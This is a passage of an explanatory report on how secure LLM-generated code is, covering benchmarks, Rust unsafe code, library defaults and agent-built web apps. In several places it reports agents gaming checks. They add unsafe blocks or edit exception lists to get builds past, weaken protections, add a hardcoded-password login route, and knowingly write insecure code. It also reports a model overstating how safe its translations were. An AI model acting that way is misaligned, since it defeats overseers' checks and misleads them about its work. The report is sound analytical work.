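De Moura and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They tested 32 models from Google, OpenAI and five developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each model family, they tested three successive flagship releases and any smaller versions that existed.

The tasks come from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The model receives part of a source file containing a function's signature, a comment describing what the function should do, and the imports it may use. It then writes the function's body. The prompts don't mention security. With 100 samples per task from each model, the study covers 380,800 programs.

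One test checks whether each program's function does its job, and another runs the function on an input designed to trigger the weakness. The results therefore don't depend on a scanner, and a model can't score well by writing harmless code that does nothing.

Suppose that 90 of a model's 100 samples for a task work, and that 60 of those are also secure. The functionality-security gap is the difference between the two rates, 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The conditional vulnerability rate (CVR) is the share of working samples that are insecure, which is 30 out of 90, or 0.33. If p samples work and b samples both work and resist the attack, then

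CVR = (p − b) / p

The gap can also allow for several attempts. With k attempts, it is the chance that at least one sample works minus the chance that at least one both works and is secure. For a task with n samples, this is

gap(k) = [C(n − b, k) − C(n − p, k)] / C(n, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from m. For one attempt, the formula reduces to (p − b) / n. For 50 attempts, the gap in the example is zero, because any 50 of the 100 samples include at least ten secure ones. De Moura and colleagues average the gap over all tasks, and they found it smaller at 50 attempts than at one in every family. But a developer typically accepts the first answer, and functional tests alone would not show which of the 50 was secure.

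On a single attempt, the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that also withstood the attack ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro among the newest flagship models. Since 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked, about 30% of its working programs were vulnerable to the attack. OpenAI's gap was 0.30 two releases earlier. Google's barely changed, because its models improved about as much at writing working code as at writing secure code.

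### Signatures and YAML files

Two weaknesses show what a library's design may contribute. The first concerns the signed tokens that many websites use to recognise logged-in users. Each token names the algorithm that produced its signature, and a program should accept only the algorithm it expects (CWE-347 covers failures to verify signatures properly). In simplified form, typical code in Python and Go looks like this:

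```python
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])   # fails without the last argument
```

```go
jwt.Parse(token, func(t *jwt.Token) (any, error) {
    return key, nil   // accepts any algorithm in the HMAC family
})
```

The Python library decodes a token only if the caller specifies an algorithm. Almost every Python sample did, and the CVR was 0.04. Insecure samples in Go, C and JavaScript checked the signature with the right key but accepted any HMAC algorithm (a method of signing data with a secret key). The CVR was 0.73 in Go and 0.71 in C. The mistake is less serious than it looks from these rates, because an outsider still can't forge a token under any HMAC algorithm without the key.

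The second weakness is unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from data it shouldn't trust. YAML is a text format for settings and similar data. PyYAML, a Python library, has a loader that can create almost any object a file describes, including one that runs a command when the program loads it. PyYAML also has a safe function:

```python
yaml.load(text, Loader=Loader)   # insecure with the loader in the prompt
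yaml.safe_load(text)             # secure
```

About one in five Python samples used `safe_load`, and all of these were secure. Every sample that used the unsafe loader failed, so the CVR for Python was 0.80. The JavaScript samples used a YAML loader that is safe by default, and their CVR was 0.00.

The YAML comparison is flawed because the Python prompt itself imports the unsafe loader. The 0.80 for Python therefore reflects both how readily models use what the prompt provides and what they would choose themselves. The zero for JavaScript may also rest on fewer samples than it appears to. The benchmark tests this weakness only in those two languages, and De Moura and colleagues report that the newest DeepSeek models were insecure on almost every working sample for it. If none of the JavaScript samples was insecure, nearly all of these models' working samples must have been in Python.

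### How much work the safe option takes

In cross-site scripting tasks, models had to add code to escape the user's text in every language. Python and Go have a function that does this in one call, while in C the model has to write its own. De Moura and colleagues found that models escaped text least often in C. Google's smaller Flash models brought their CVR close to zero in Go and Python, but every working C sample from Gemini 3.7 Flash was insecure. The insecure samples joined the strings without escaping the user's text, as in `strcat(message, username)`.

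| What the language or library offers | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The caller must make the choice explicitly | Signature algorithm in Python | CVR 0.04 |
| The ordinary function is safe | YAML in JavaScript | CVR 0.00 |
| The caller can leave the choice out | Signature algorithm in Go | CVR 0.73 |
| A safe function exists, but the prompt imports the unsafe loader | YAML in Python | CVR 0.80 |
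| The model has to write the protection itself | Cross-site scripting in C | All working samples from Gemini 3.7 Flash insecure |

Models can also write safer code when an unsafe tool is missing. Some tasks ask for a function that unpacks an archive, where a path traversal flaw lets an attacker's file land outside the target folder. Python samples called the library's `extractall` function without a filter, and C and C++ samples copied an example from the prompt that had no path check. Go had no such function or example, so most Go samples unpacked the files one by one and included a check. Python samples did better than JavaScript samples at evaluating a formula typed by a user. Python's standard library can parse an expression without running it, while JavaScript samples mostly passed the text to `eval`, which runs it as code.

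These results fit de Moura and colleagues' explanation that models take the shortest path the language or the prompt offers. If so, library authors can improve generated code by making the shortest path safe, sometimes even after the code has been written. Python 3.14, for example, made `extractall` apply a protective filter to tar archives by default. A generated program that unpacks files outside the target folder on an older version of Python should raise an error on 3.14 without being edited.

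A safe default also protects developers when they change models. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest average CVR. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek all made the same new mistake in a text search. Earlier models' code searched for the user's words literally, but the new models' code treated them as a regular expression, a type of search pattern. Some patterns take so long to match that an attacker can use them to tie up the server. Go's standard regular expression engine guarantees that matching time grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so this attack has far less effect in Go.

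### Why memory-safe Go did badly

The averages by language give less support to safe defaults. C had the highest average CVR, followed by Go and C++, then JavaScript and Python. Go ranked second even though it is memory-safe, apart from the data races described earlier. The tasks mostly test mistakes that memory safety doesn't prevent, such as path traversal, log injection and weak signature checks. A team that moves from C++ to Go removes most memory errors but still needs safe libraries to prevent these other mistakes.

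Every model had its lowest CVR on CWEval's separate group of C tasks for memory errors. These tasks are short, self-contained functions, so the low rates don't show that models can do without memory-safe languages. In a large program, the code that frees an object may be far from the code that uses it, as in Kern's example of the repaired memory leak. The newest models are also not reliably better, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had a rate of zero on out-of-bounds reads and OpenAI's newest models did worse.

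Other evidence points the opposite way. De Moura and colleagues report that Tihanyi and colleagues applied formal verification to 331,000 C programs written by nine models and found at least 62% of them vulnerable. Part of the difference may be because a verifier considers inputs that a fixed attack test never tries. The choice of programs and models may also explain part of it.

Log injection (CWE-117) occurred at close to the maximum rate in every language and with almost every model. If a program writes a user's message to its log unchanged, the user can include a line break and forge a second entry. To prevent this, the program only has to remove or encode line breaks. Models can evidently write this kind of code, since GPT-5 did so in more than half of its working samples for a similar weakness in web headers, but they rarely do it for logs when the prompt doesn't mention security. Some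 libraries handle it automatically. The text and JSON handlers in Go's `slog` package encode line breaks in messages, so a program that sends every entry through one of them doesn't need the model to add this step. But the package's default handler writes messages unchanged, so someone still has to choose the text or JSON handler.

### Limits of the language comparisons

Several CWEs are tested by only one or two tasks, so one unusual prompt can account for a large difference between languages. De Moura and colleagues treat the results for these CWEs as observations about the tasks, not about the weaknesses in general. In an earlier study using the same benchmark, Cannavale and colleagues compared only the overall gap in each language. They found that it developed similarly across the five languages and concluded that language was not a main factor. The two conclusions are compatible, because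 a library that prevents one weakness may have little effect on an average across 31 weaknesses.

Besides their libraries, the languages differ in how much of their code models have seen and which communities wrote it. A Python sample, for example, might name its signature algorithm partly because most published Python examples do. The benchmark has no tasks in Rust, so it can't show whether models write safer code under Rust's rules or how often they resort to `unsafe`.

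Testing a single function can also miss protection elsewhere. For example, Go's standard web server replaces line breaks in header values with spaces before sending them. A test that examines only a function's output would count the function as insecure even if the server would make that output harmless. An isolated function can also look safer than it is, because the test doesn't cover what other code does with the result.

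### Complete applications

BaxBench avoids some of these limits by testing models on whole web backends, the part of an application that runs on the server. It combines 28 applications with 14 frameworks in six languages, for 392 tasks. According to de Moura and colleagues, its exploits succeed against around half of the applications that pass the functional tests. In the benchmark's original 2025 tests, models also did worse in less popular frameworks. A framework with good defaults may therefore lose some of its advantage if models have seen little code that uses it. Because frameworks differ in popularity as well as defaults, the benchmark can't easily separate the two effects.

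Frameworks that restrict a program's design don't necessarily make it secure. In *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), models wrote complete Chrome extensions, which must follow the browser's rules for permissions and communication. The extensions worked, but they had vulnerabilities in 18% to 50% of the scenarios, depending on the model.

Coding agents also do much better on function than on security. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, which sells security tools, tests agents on real-world tasks. In April 2026, the Cursor agent with GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for function and 24.0% for security. OpenAI's Codex agent with the same model scored 62.6% and 22.4%. Changing the software around the model changed the function score by about 22 points but the security score by less than two.

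### Veracode's figures by language and weakness

Veracode, which sells a code scanner, publishes the most widely quoted pass rates for generated code. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses. In these tests, models write single functions, not complete applications. Veracode checks the results with its own scanner, so a pass means only that the scanner found no flaw.

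| Language | Pass rate | Weakness | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62% | Insecure cryptographic algorithms | 86% |
| C# | 58% | SQL injection | 82% |
| JavaScript | 57% | Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Java | 29% | Log injection | 13% |

Veracode's figures from July are almost identical. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the figure for each weakness differs from the earlier one by at most one percentage point, and its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives 63% for Python and 30% for Java. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tests.

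Veracode gives the overall pass rate as 55%. Each language and each weakness accounts for a quarter of the tasks, so both halves of the table should average to that rate, but the languages average 51.5% and the weaknesses 49%. Veracode may have averaged over different groups of models. The large differences within the table are probably more reliable than the total.

All four languages are memory-safe, but the pass rate varies by a factor of two. Veracode suspects that models learned their Java from old code written before modern security frameworks. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) summarises a study that supports this, although it also relied on scanners. On 200 tasks, many models used outdated methods instead of newer security features, such as those in Java 17. Adding a safe feature to a language may therefore have little effect on generated code for years, unless the library also removes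 the old function or makes it safe.

Veracode attributes the contrast between SQL injection and cross-site scripting to the difficulty of following data through a program. Another possible cause is that the function that runs a query accepts parameters directly, while escaping needs an extra step in code without an auto-escaping template. The testing method may matter too. On CWEval, which runs real attacks, OpenAI's newest flagship had a CVR of zero for cross-site scripting. Models did badly on log injection in both Veracode's tests and CWEval.

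Even the high rate for SQL injection does not guarantee safe code. If a program contained 30 queries and each had an independent 18% chance of a flaw, only about one program in 400 would have no flawed queries.

### How models compare with human programmers

Safe defaults were designed for human programmers, so they will help models most if models make the same kinds of mistake. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 pairs of human-written and model-written functions in Python, Java and C. The human versions came from more than 34,000 GitHub repositories, and models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen wrote theirs from a description of each function.

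The Semgrep scanner reported more weaknesses, and more severe ones, in the models' Python and Java than in the human code. In C, however, the models' code had fewer high-severity memory errors. This agrees with the low CVR on CWEval's memory tasks and suggests that injection and similar mistakes deserve at least as much attention as memory errors when models write the code.

The comparison is imperfect because scanners miss many flaws, and may miss different proportions in human and generated code. The models' functions were also only about half as long as the human ones. Some of the human code may have been longer because it handled cases that the description left out, and every extra line of C is another place for a memory error. The models in the main comparison are also no longer current. When Improta and colleagues checked a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, Semgrep flagged about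 a third of its answers. They had chosen tasks that tended to cause problems, so the rate for ordinary code is probably lower.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed only a library or framework while keeping the model, language and task the same. Ong and Vikati (2026) come closest in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*. They asked two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, to build the same web application in two existing repositories. The prompts specified features such as login, file uploads and search but left the security choices to the agents. Each agent built the application three times in each repository, and Ong and Vikati ran 33 exploit tests against the results. They concluded that the headline scores "mostly tell a framework story". This supports the idea that defaults matter more than the choice of agent, but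 the study had only 12 sessions, and the two repositories may differ in more than their defaults.

A controlled experiment would not be difficult. A team could give one model the same Python task twice, with PyYAML's unsafe loader among the imports in one prompt and its safe loader in the other. It could do the same with two versions of a token library, only one of which requires the caller to name an algorithm. De Moura and colleagues advise developers to put secure functions in the model's context, but they based this advice on patterns in their samples and didn't test it.

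Researchers have tried changing the model instead. *CWEval* (2025) tested a model trained with SafeCoder, a method for teaching models to write secure code. Its code was both working and secure much less often than the original model's. A stricter library could have a similar effect if models can't use it reliably, so an experiment would have to measure how often the code works as well as CVR. It would also have to count how often the model turns the protection off, since that may be the shortest way to get past a compiler error.

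## Where can the guarantee fail?

A guarantee can fail even if nobody intends harm. Someone may turn it off to get a program working, the trusted base may contain a mistake, or the language may not fully enforce the types the guarantee depends on.

### Escape hatches in generated code

Safe languages and libraries usually include an escape hatch for cases their designers couldn't cover. React has `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, query builders accept raw SQL, and TypeScript's `as` lets a developer overrule the compiler about a value's type. In Rust, as Cook and colleagues explain, an `unsafe` block allows five operations that the compiler doesn't check for memory safety. One of these is following a raw pointer, which is enough to defeat the borrowing rules. The earlier example of a vector that moves while a reference points into it compiles after a small change:

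```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first: *const i32 = &v[0];       // a raw pointer, not a reference
v.push(4);                           // the compiler now accepts this
println!("{}", unsafe { *first });   // reads freed memory
```

About one in four Rust projects uses `unsafe`, according to *deepSURF* (Androutsopoulos and Bianchi, 2025). Developers use it for features that safe Rust can't express, for speed, or because code that satisfies the compiler is hard to write. Models also seem to use it for the last reason. *AdaTrans* (2026), which describes a system for translating C into Rust, reports that models frequently add `unsafe` blocks or raw pointers when the compiler rejects their code for breaking the borrowing rules. This removes the error message but may not fix the mistake.

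How much `unsafe` code a model writes depends heavily on the prompt. *CRUST-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for translating C into safe Rust, found little `unsafe` code in models' output, probably because the prompt included an instruction to avoid it. The models instead made many type and borrowing errors, which are safer because the compiler rejects the program before it can run.

A model's own account of its code is less useful. In *LLM4C2Rust* (2026), o3-mini often added `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which makes the compiler reject `unsafe` anywhere in that library or program. Its translations were still less reliable than those of larger models, and it often overstated how much safer they were. Giving GPT-4-Turbo extra reference material worked better, cutting the `unsafe` lines in its translation of one program from 114 to 1. All three studies concern translation from C, which relies heavily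 on pointers, so they don't show how often models use `unsafe` in new code.

Models can also remove escape hatches. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to look for needless `unsafe` code in git2, a Rust library for working with Git. The model removed 85 `unsafe` keywords, and the library still built and passed its tests with each patch.

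*AgenticTyper* (2026) lets agents that add types to old JavaScript projects suppress a type error only when they can't fix it without changing what the program does. The agent adds `@ts-expect-error`, a comment that hides the error on the next line. It must also explain the comment and mark any real bug for a person to examine.

### Unsound functions in Rust libraries

A Rust program with no `unsafe` code of its own can still read freed memory if a library it uses contains a mistake. Momeu and Sen give an example with ssh2, a library for secure remote connections, adapted here:

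```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
// ... open a session with a server ...
let methods = session.auth_methods("alice")?;   // refers to libssh2's memory
session.auth_methods("alice")?;                 // libssh2 frees that memory
println!("{methods}");                          // use after free
```

ssh2 is a binding, a library that lets Rust programs call one written in another language, in this case the C library libssh2. The first call returns a reference to text in libssh2's memory, and the second call makes libssh2 free that text. But the method's Rust signature allows the program to keep the reference for as long as the session lasts. The compiler checks callers only against the signature, so it accepts the program. The `forbid` line doesn't help because it doesn't apply to the libraries a program uses.

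The binding's developers could fix this by returning a copy of the text. They could also make the method require a mutable reference to the session, so the compiler would reject the second call while `methods` was still in use.

A function is unsound if safe code can cause undefined behaviour by calling it. Momeu and Sen had agents audit 16 widely used Rust libraries, including bindings to OpenSSL and SQLite, and confirmed 225 cases of undefined behaviour. In 202 of these cases, the program that triggered the error contained no `unsafe` code.

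| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The library used a length, pointer or other value without checking it | 66 |
| A reference or pointer outlived the memory it pointed to | 60 |
| The library allowed threads to share something they could not safely share | 23 |
| The code broke Rust's rules about overlapping references | 21 |
| A callback ran at the wrong time or after its data had gone | 14 |
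| A number overflowed or changed when it passed between languages | 12 |
| Other mistakes | 29 |

A single line of library code can break Rust's guarantee against data races. The compiler normally works out which types are safe to pass between threads, but a programmer can declare a type safe by hand with `unsafe impl Send`. The git2 library contained such a declaration for a type called `Diff`, which holds a pointer to a repository that two threads must not use at once. Programs written in safe Rust could therefore cause a data race. A race detector reported the problem in all ten test runs, but without the detector the program finished normally.

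Most of the 225 cases are probably not exploitable. A program usually has to call the library in an unusual way to trigger the error, and with current compilers, breaking the rules about overlapping references doesn't corrupt memory. The mistakes are still real, and maintainers have fixed 26 of the 83 findings that Momeu and Sen reported and rejected none. The audit is also consistent with Android's very low vulnerability rate for Rust, because the audit counted any unsound function, exploitable or not, and mostly covered libraries that wrap C or C++ code.

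Exploitable flaws do occur. Androutsopoulos and Bianchi report that about 27% of the bugs in RustSec, a database of security advisories for Rust libraries, involve memory corruption. Their tool uses a language model to write test programs and a fuzzer to run them. It found 20 known bugs and six new ones in 27 libraries with known memory-safety flaws.

### Why reviewers need to read the whole module

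Kern advises reviewers to read the whole module around an `unsafe` block, because code elsewhere in the module can break the invariant the block depends on. Suppose a model adds this method to the simplified `Vec` shown earlier:

```rust
pub fn add_places(&mut self, extra: usize) {
    self.len += extra;   // allocates no memory
}
```

The compiler accepts the method because code inside the module may change the private field `len`. If a vector holds three numbers and a program adds five places, `len` becomes 8. A call to `index(7)` then passes the bounds check and reads beyond the vector's block of memory. The mistake is in safe code and the `unsafe` block in `index` is unchanged, so a reviewer who looked only at changes to `unsafe` blocks would miss it.

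Reading an `unsafe` block may not be enough to tell whether it is correct, as CVE-2020-35904, a vulnerability in a Rust queue, shows. *Symbolic Execution Meets Multi-LLM Orchestration* (Abdelrazek and Lee, 2026) reproduces the code, in which the queue frees its memory with a call that reads the memory's size from a field. The call is correct only if that size matches what the queue allocated, so a reviewer has to find the code that set the field. Clippy, Rust's standard tool for spotting suspicious code, gave no warning.

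Developers can make this review easier by putting `unsafe` code in small, separate modules. If `Vec` shared a module with a thousand lines of application code, reviewers would have to check all of that code for changes to `len`.

### A flaw in React's server code

A mistake in the trusted base can expose many applications at once. On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React Server Components, a feature that lets parts of a React application run on the server (CVE-2025-55182). The browser sends a web request, which React decodes into a function call on the server. React (2025) disclosed that an attacker could run code on the server without logging in by sending a specially written request. The flaw received the highest possible severity score, 10.0. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025) attributes it to unsafe deserialization, the same class of mistake as in the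 YAML tests described earlier.

Developers of affected applications could have done little to prevent this. The attack worked reliably against default settings, according to Snyk's *Security Advisory* (2025). The React team warned that an application might be vulnerable even if it defined no server functions. Next.js, React Router and four other frameworks and build tools depended on the faulty packages or included them. Applications that used React only in the browser were not affected.

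An attacker who controls the server can change any page and send any query, even if React's escaping and the application's parameterized queries are both correct. A guarantee against one class of vulnerability therefore depends on the trusted base being free of other severe vulnerability classes.

React published a fix on 3 December, four days after the report, and hosting companies put temporary protections in place. Developers didn't have to find and correct a mistake in their own code, but an application stayed vulnerable until its developers installed the new version. Qualys' *React Server Components (RSC) Remote Code Execution Vulnerabilities* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, acknowledged active attacks.

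Rust's standard library is also part of a trusted base. Momeu and Sen note that Microsoft researchers recently found soundness bugs in it with an AI-assisted scanner. Proofs can reduce this risk only if they keep up with the code, which didn't happen with Wasmtime's compiler. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) notes that a new version of the standard library appears every six weeks.

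### Gaps in the language

Type invariants work only if every value has its declared type and outside code can't change private fields. Kern points out that some widely used languages don't fully guarantee either condition.

TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, and its designers deliberately left the type system unsound, partly so that developers could add types to a program gradually. This example uses no cast, but it puts a user's text into a list of trusted queries:

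```ts
const queries: TrustedSql[] = [];
const texts: (TrustedSql | string)[] = queries;   // the same array
texts.push(input);                                // accepted
db.run(queries[0]);                               // passes a plain string
```

The compiler allows the second line because every `TrustedSql` is either a `TrustedSql` or a string. But `queries` and `texts` are two names for one array, so adding the user's text to `texts` also adds it to `queries`. In the last line, the compiler still treats the first element as a `TrustedSql`. JavaScript doesn't keep these types when the program runs, so it doesn't catch the mistake either.

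The library can close this gap with a check at run time. For example, `TrustedSql` could store its text in a JavaScript private field, whose name starts with `#`. A plain string has no such field, so `db.run` would raise an error when reading it.

Java's types are stricter, but a feature called reflection lets a program find a private field by name and change it. Developers can trigger this without knowing it, because some libraries use reflection to fill in fields when they rebuild objects from stored data. If such a library rebuilt a `TrustedSqlString` from a web request, it could put an attacker's text in the private field without calling any of the functions that maintain the invariant. Java's module system can block this, but only for code packaged as a module.

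In Go, reflection can't change another package's private fields. Rust has no built-in reflection of this kind, so code outside a module can change its private fields only by using `unsafe`.

| Language | How a program can break a type invariant | What a team can do |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Casts, the `any` type, and unsound assignments like the one above | Restrict casts and `any`, and check values again at run time |
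| Java | Reflection | Restrict reflection to approved libraries |
| Go | The `unsafe` package and some data races | Restrict imports of `unsafe`, and test for races |
| Rust | `unsafe` code | Restrict `unsafe` to approved modules |

Rust has also had accidental gaps, whereas TypeScript's gaps are part of its design. According to a vulnerability listing on CVELogic, version 1.34 of Rust's standard library let programs replace the `type_id` method, so safe code could convert a value of any type to any other type and corrupt memory (CVE-2019-12083). Rust's maintainers fixed this in version 1.34.2.

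### Forbidding risky operations in the build

Kern's remedy is the build check described earlier, which rejects risky operations outside a list of modules that experts have reviewed. In a small Rust project, one command can find `unsafe` code outside the approved files:

```sh
grep -rlw unsafe --include='*.rs' src | sort | comm -23 - safety/allowed.txt
```

The command prints the name of each Rust file in the project that contains the word `unsafe` and isn't in `allowed.txt`, a sorted list of exceptions. The build fails if the command prints anything. A text search can't reliably identify calls to a raw query function, because other types may have methods with the same name. Finding those calls requires a tool that uses type information, such as Error Prone for Java.

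When the build rejects a risky operation, Kern recommends that the error message name the safe alternative. Developers then get the advice when they need it, instead of relying on what they remember from a training course. This may also help models, since a message such as "use `safesql.New`" shows them an easy way to fix the program without an escape hatch.

Most of the effort goes into building the safe libraries. If they don't cover nearly everything developers need, the experts will receive more requests for exceptions than they can review, and projects will have to wait. Google can reuse the libraries across hundreds of applications, with a small security team supporting thousands of developers. A company with only one or two applications would have to rely mostly on languages and frameworks that others maintain.

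This approach again requires checking finished code, which is uncertain, but only for the modules on the list. These modules usually make up a small part of the program and change less often than the rest, so experts can spend more time on each one, though they can still miss mistakes. The libraries in Momeu and Sen's audit each had between 8.9 million and 1.5 billion downloads.

Language models can help with the review, at a median cost of $44 per audit. In a separate experiment, Momeu and Sen ran 24 audits of git2 and had another model judge the 838 findings, of which it rated only one false. However, 15 of the 51 defects not already public appeared in just one audit, so another audit might well have found more, and a single audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a module is safe.

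*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) reports less favourable results. It tested four models on the vulnerable and repaired code for 42 known memory-safety flaws in Rust libraries. The models correctly classified 56% to 65% of the samples, while always answering "vulnerable" would have scored roughly 55%. Misleading comments and names made them about 27% worse at finding the faulty lines. The two results are compatible because an agent that chooses what to report can leave out uncertain cases, while these models had to answer for every sample.

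### When a model can change the rules

A ban on `unsafe` gives little protection if the model writing the code can also lift the ban. A model trying to fix a failed build might add its file to `allowed.txt`, delete the `forbid` line or turn off TypeScript's strict mode. Any of these may be the quickest way to make the build pass, so a model could do them without bad intent. After such a change, a successful build would no longer show that the vulnerability class is absent.

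Nobody seems to have measured how often agents do this. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied proposed changes to the files that configure servers and cloud services. Its estimates suggest that agents whose involvement is undisclosed broaden permissions more often than people do, but it did not establish a firm difference.

Ordinary code review may not catch such a change either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written changes with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 57.63%, people alone reviewed 8.08%, and both reviewed the rest. Some people may have read changes without leaving a comment, but a team can't assume that an expert will notice a new line in the exception list.

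The team therefore needs to treat the list, the check and the compiler settings as part of the trusted base. The build server should take them from an approved version of the project, not from the change under review. Only the experts should be able to approve edits to them, including exceptions that an agent proposes.

This protection doesn't cover escape hatches in ordinary source files. An agent can write `@SuppressWarnings` or `@ts-expect-error` beside the code it wants to exempt, so the build also has to reject these comments and annotations unless an expert has approved them. Rust makes this easier because its `forbid` setting, unlike the weaker `deny`, doesn't allow local exceptions. An agent that needs `unsafe` then has to stop and ask, which should happen rarely if the safe libraries cover most of its work.

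## Which harms can still be written?

A program can do harm even if every guarantee described so far holds. Its author may have broken a rule that isn't built into any language or library, for example by letting any customer cancel any order. The author may also have intended the harm rather than made a mistake.

### What coding agents get right and wrong

Tenzai, which sells an automated security tester, gave five coding agents the same prompts for three web applications. The agents were Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*. The prompts specified features and technology but gave no security advice. According to the abstract of a talk about the study at the AppSec Day Israel security conference (2026), the researchers examined the 15 applications with three scanners and two AI agents, one of them Tenzai's own product, and people verified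 every finding. They found 70 vulnerabilities (SecurityWeek reports 69), but no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaws.

The agents consistently used parameterized queries. They often failed to sanitize users' input, but the front-end frameworks kept this from becoming exploitable. They did much worse at authorization, enforcing simple access rules reasonably well but struggling as the rules became more complex, even though the prompts described them in detail.

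Tenzai profits when people worry about generated code, so its finding of no injection flaws is more convincing than its total flaw count. But the sample is only 15 applications, which aren't independent because they share three specifications. Even if they were independent, finding no injection flaws would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with such flaws in up to 18% of similar applications. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test of three agents by another vendor, DryRun Security, whose chief executive also complains of missing protections and faulty login logic.

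Injection was common in a much larger sample. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications in which agents had written at least 90% of the commits and lines, and audited 200 that were live on the internet. Agents produced 11,150 raw reports, which the team reduced to 1,186 confirmed flaws by merging duplicates and checking whether each was exploitable. Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one flaw. Broken access control (missing or faulty checks on who may do what) affected 64% of the applications, and injection affected 54%.

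The two studies may differ partly because Deng and colleagues count every kind of injection, including a command injection flaw that gave full control of one application's server. Agents can also bypass a safe framework. In one application, the agent used `document.write` to put text from an outside response into the page without escaping it.

### Missing authorization

Authorization is hard to build into a library because each application has its own rules. *ABSENTIA* (Arlindo L., 2026) describes authorization as a relation that determines who may act on what, whereas injection is a flow of untrusted input into a dangerous operation.

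Types can still exclude part of the problem. One application in Deng and colleagues' sample required a key for a new group of functions but left 11 older handlers open. Half-finished changes like this caused 9.3% of all the flaws. If the operations behind those handlers had required a proof value like `CanRead`, the old handlers would no longer have compiled.

In another application, the login code looked up the user's email address and logged them in without checking a password. The agent had left a comment as a reminder to add the check later. A proof value doesn't help here, because the login code is the module that creates `Session` values, and all the other modules rely on it.

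A security mechanism can be available and still fail to protect data if its rules are inadequate. This happened with websites made with Lovable, a platform that builds applications from users' descriptions. Their databases supported row-level security, but according to the official record (CVE-2025-48757, severity 9.3 out of 10), which Deng and colleagues cite, the policies were insufficient, and attackers could access users' data without logging in. Sites of this kind often query the database directly from the visitor's browser, with no server code in between, so the policies are the only protection.

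A stricter default could prevent some of these leaks. If a table has row-level security turned on but no policies, PostgreSQL returns no rows to ordinary accounts. If a platform turned it on for every new table, a forgotten policy would break a page instead of exposing data. However, an agent might fix the page by adding a policy that gives everyone access. In Deng and colleagues' sample, 8.4% of the flaws arose when an agent weakened a protection to fix an error. One agent got around a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed username and password.

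Models can also search for missing checks and repair them, with mixed results. ABSENTIA guides agents through an application's routes and the code behind each one. It found 19 of 30 published access-control flaws, but in two of those cases it also flagged the repaired version. A second model confirmed only 51% of its findings. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), models fixed an average of 38% of 46 real flaws in one turn, and 66% with feedback and help in finding the right code. The best commercial agent fixed 79%. According to the study, the next problem is working out the intended policy.

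### Flawed business logic

*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes a business-logic flaw as an otherwise legitimate operation that violates a rule of the particular application. Its main example comes from Graylog, a log management program, in which a user could create an access token as the administrator. Creating tokens is a normal feature, and the only problem was that the token belonged to the administrator instead of the user.

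Tenzai's prompts didn't specify that the quantity in a shop order must be positive. Four of the five agents accepted negative orders, and three allowed products with negative prices. The `Quantity` type shown earlier would prevent negative orders, but only if somebody thought of the rule. Some rules are common enough for a library to supply. A `Price` type that rejects negative numbers would suit nearly every shop, with a separate type for refunds. Only the owner knows other rules, such as whether a customer may combine two discount codes.

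Deng and colleagues traced 55.5% of the flaws in their sample to security requirements that the user had not mentioned in the request. Many of these requirements, such as hashing passwords before storing them, are the same in every application, so a framework can handle them.

### Can prompts supply the missing rules?

Deng and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help. They chose 70 flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times under each of eight conditions. The table shows seven of the conditions.

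| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Prompt asks for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

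The detailed prompts did worst, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement. Two easy changes more than halved the rate at which the flaw returned, but about one run in nine still reproduced it. Across all eight conditions, the flaw returned in 434 runs, and in 90 of those the agent acknowledged the risk but wrote the insecure code anyway.

### Server-side request forgery

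In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gives a server the address of an internal service that outsiders can't reach, and the server fetches it. Tenzai designed one of its applications to invite this vulnerability, and all five agents introduced it.

Like Tymshare's compiler, the server has access that the attacker lacks and uses it on the attacker's behalf. OWASP moved SSRF into the broken access control category in its 2025 list of the ten most serious risks to web applications.

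Ordinary input checks don't catch the attack, because the address is well formed and the feature exists to fetch addresses. Capabilities work well if the program needs only a few known destinations, because the host can supply a binding for each one instead of general network access.

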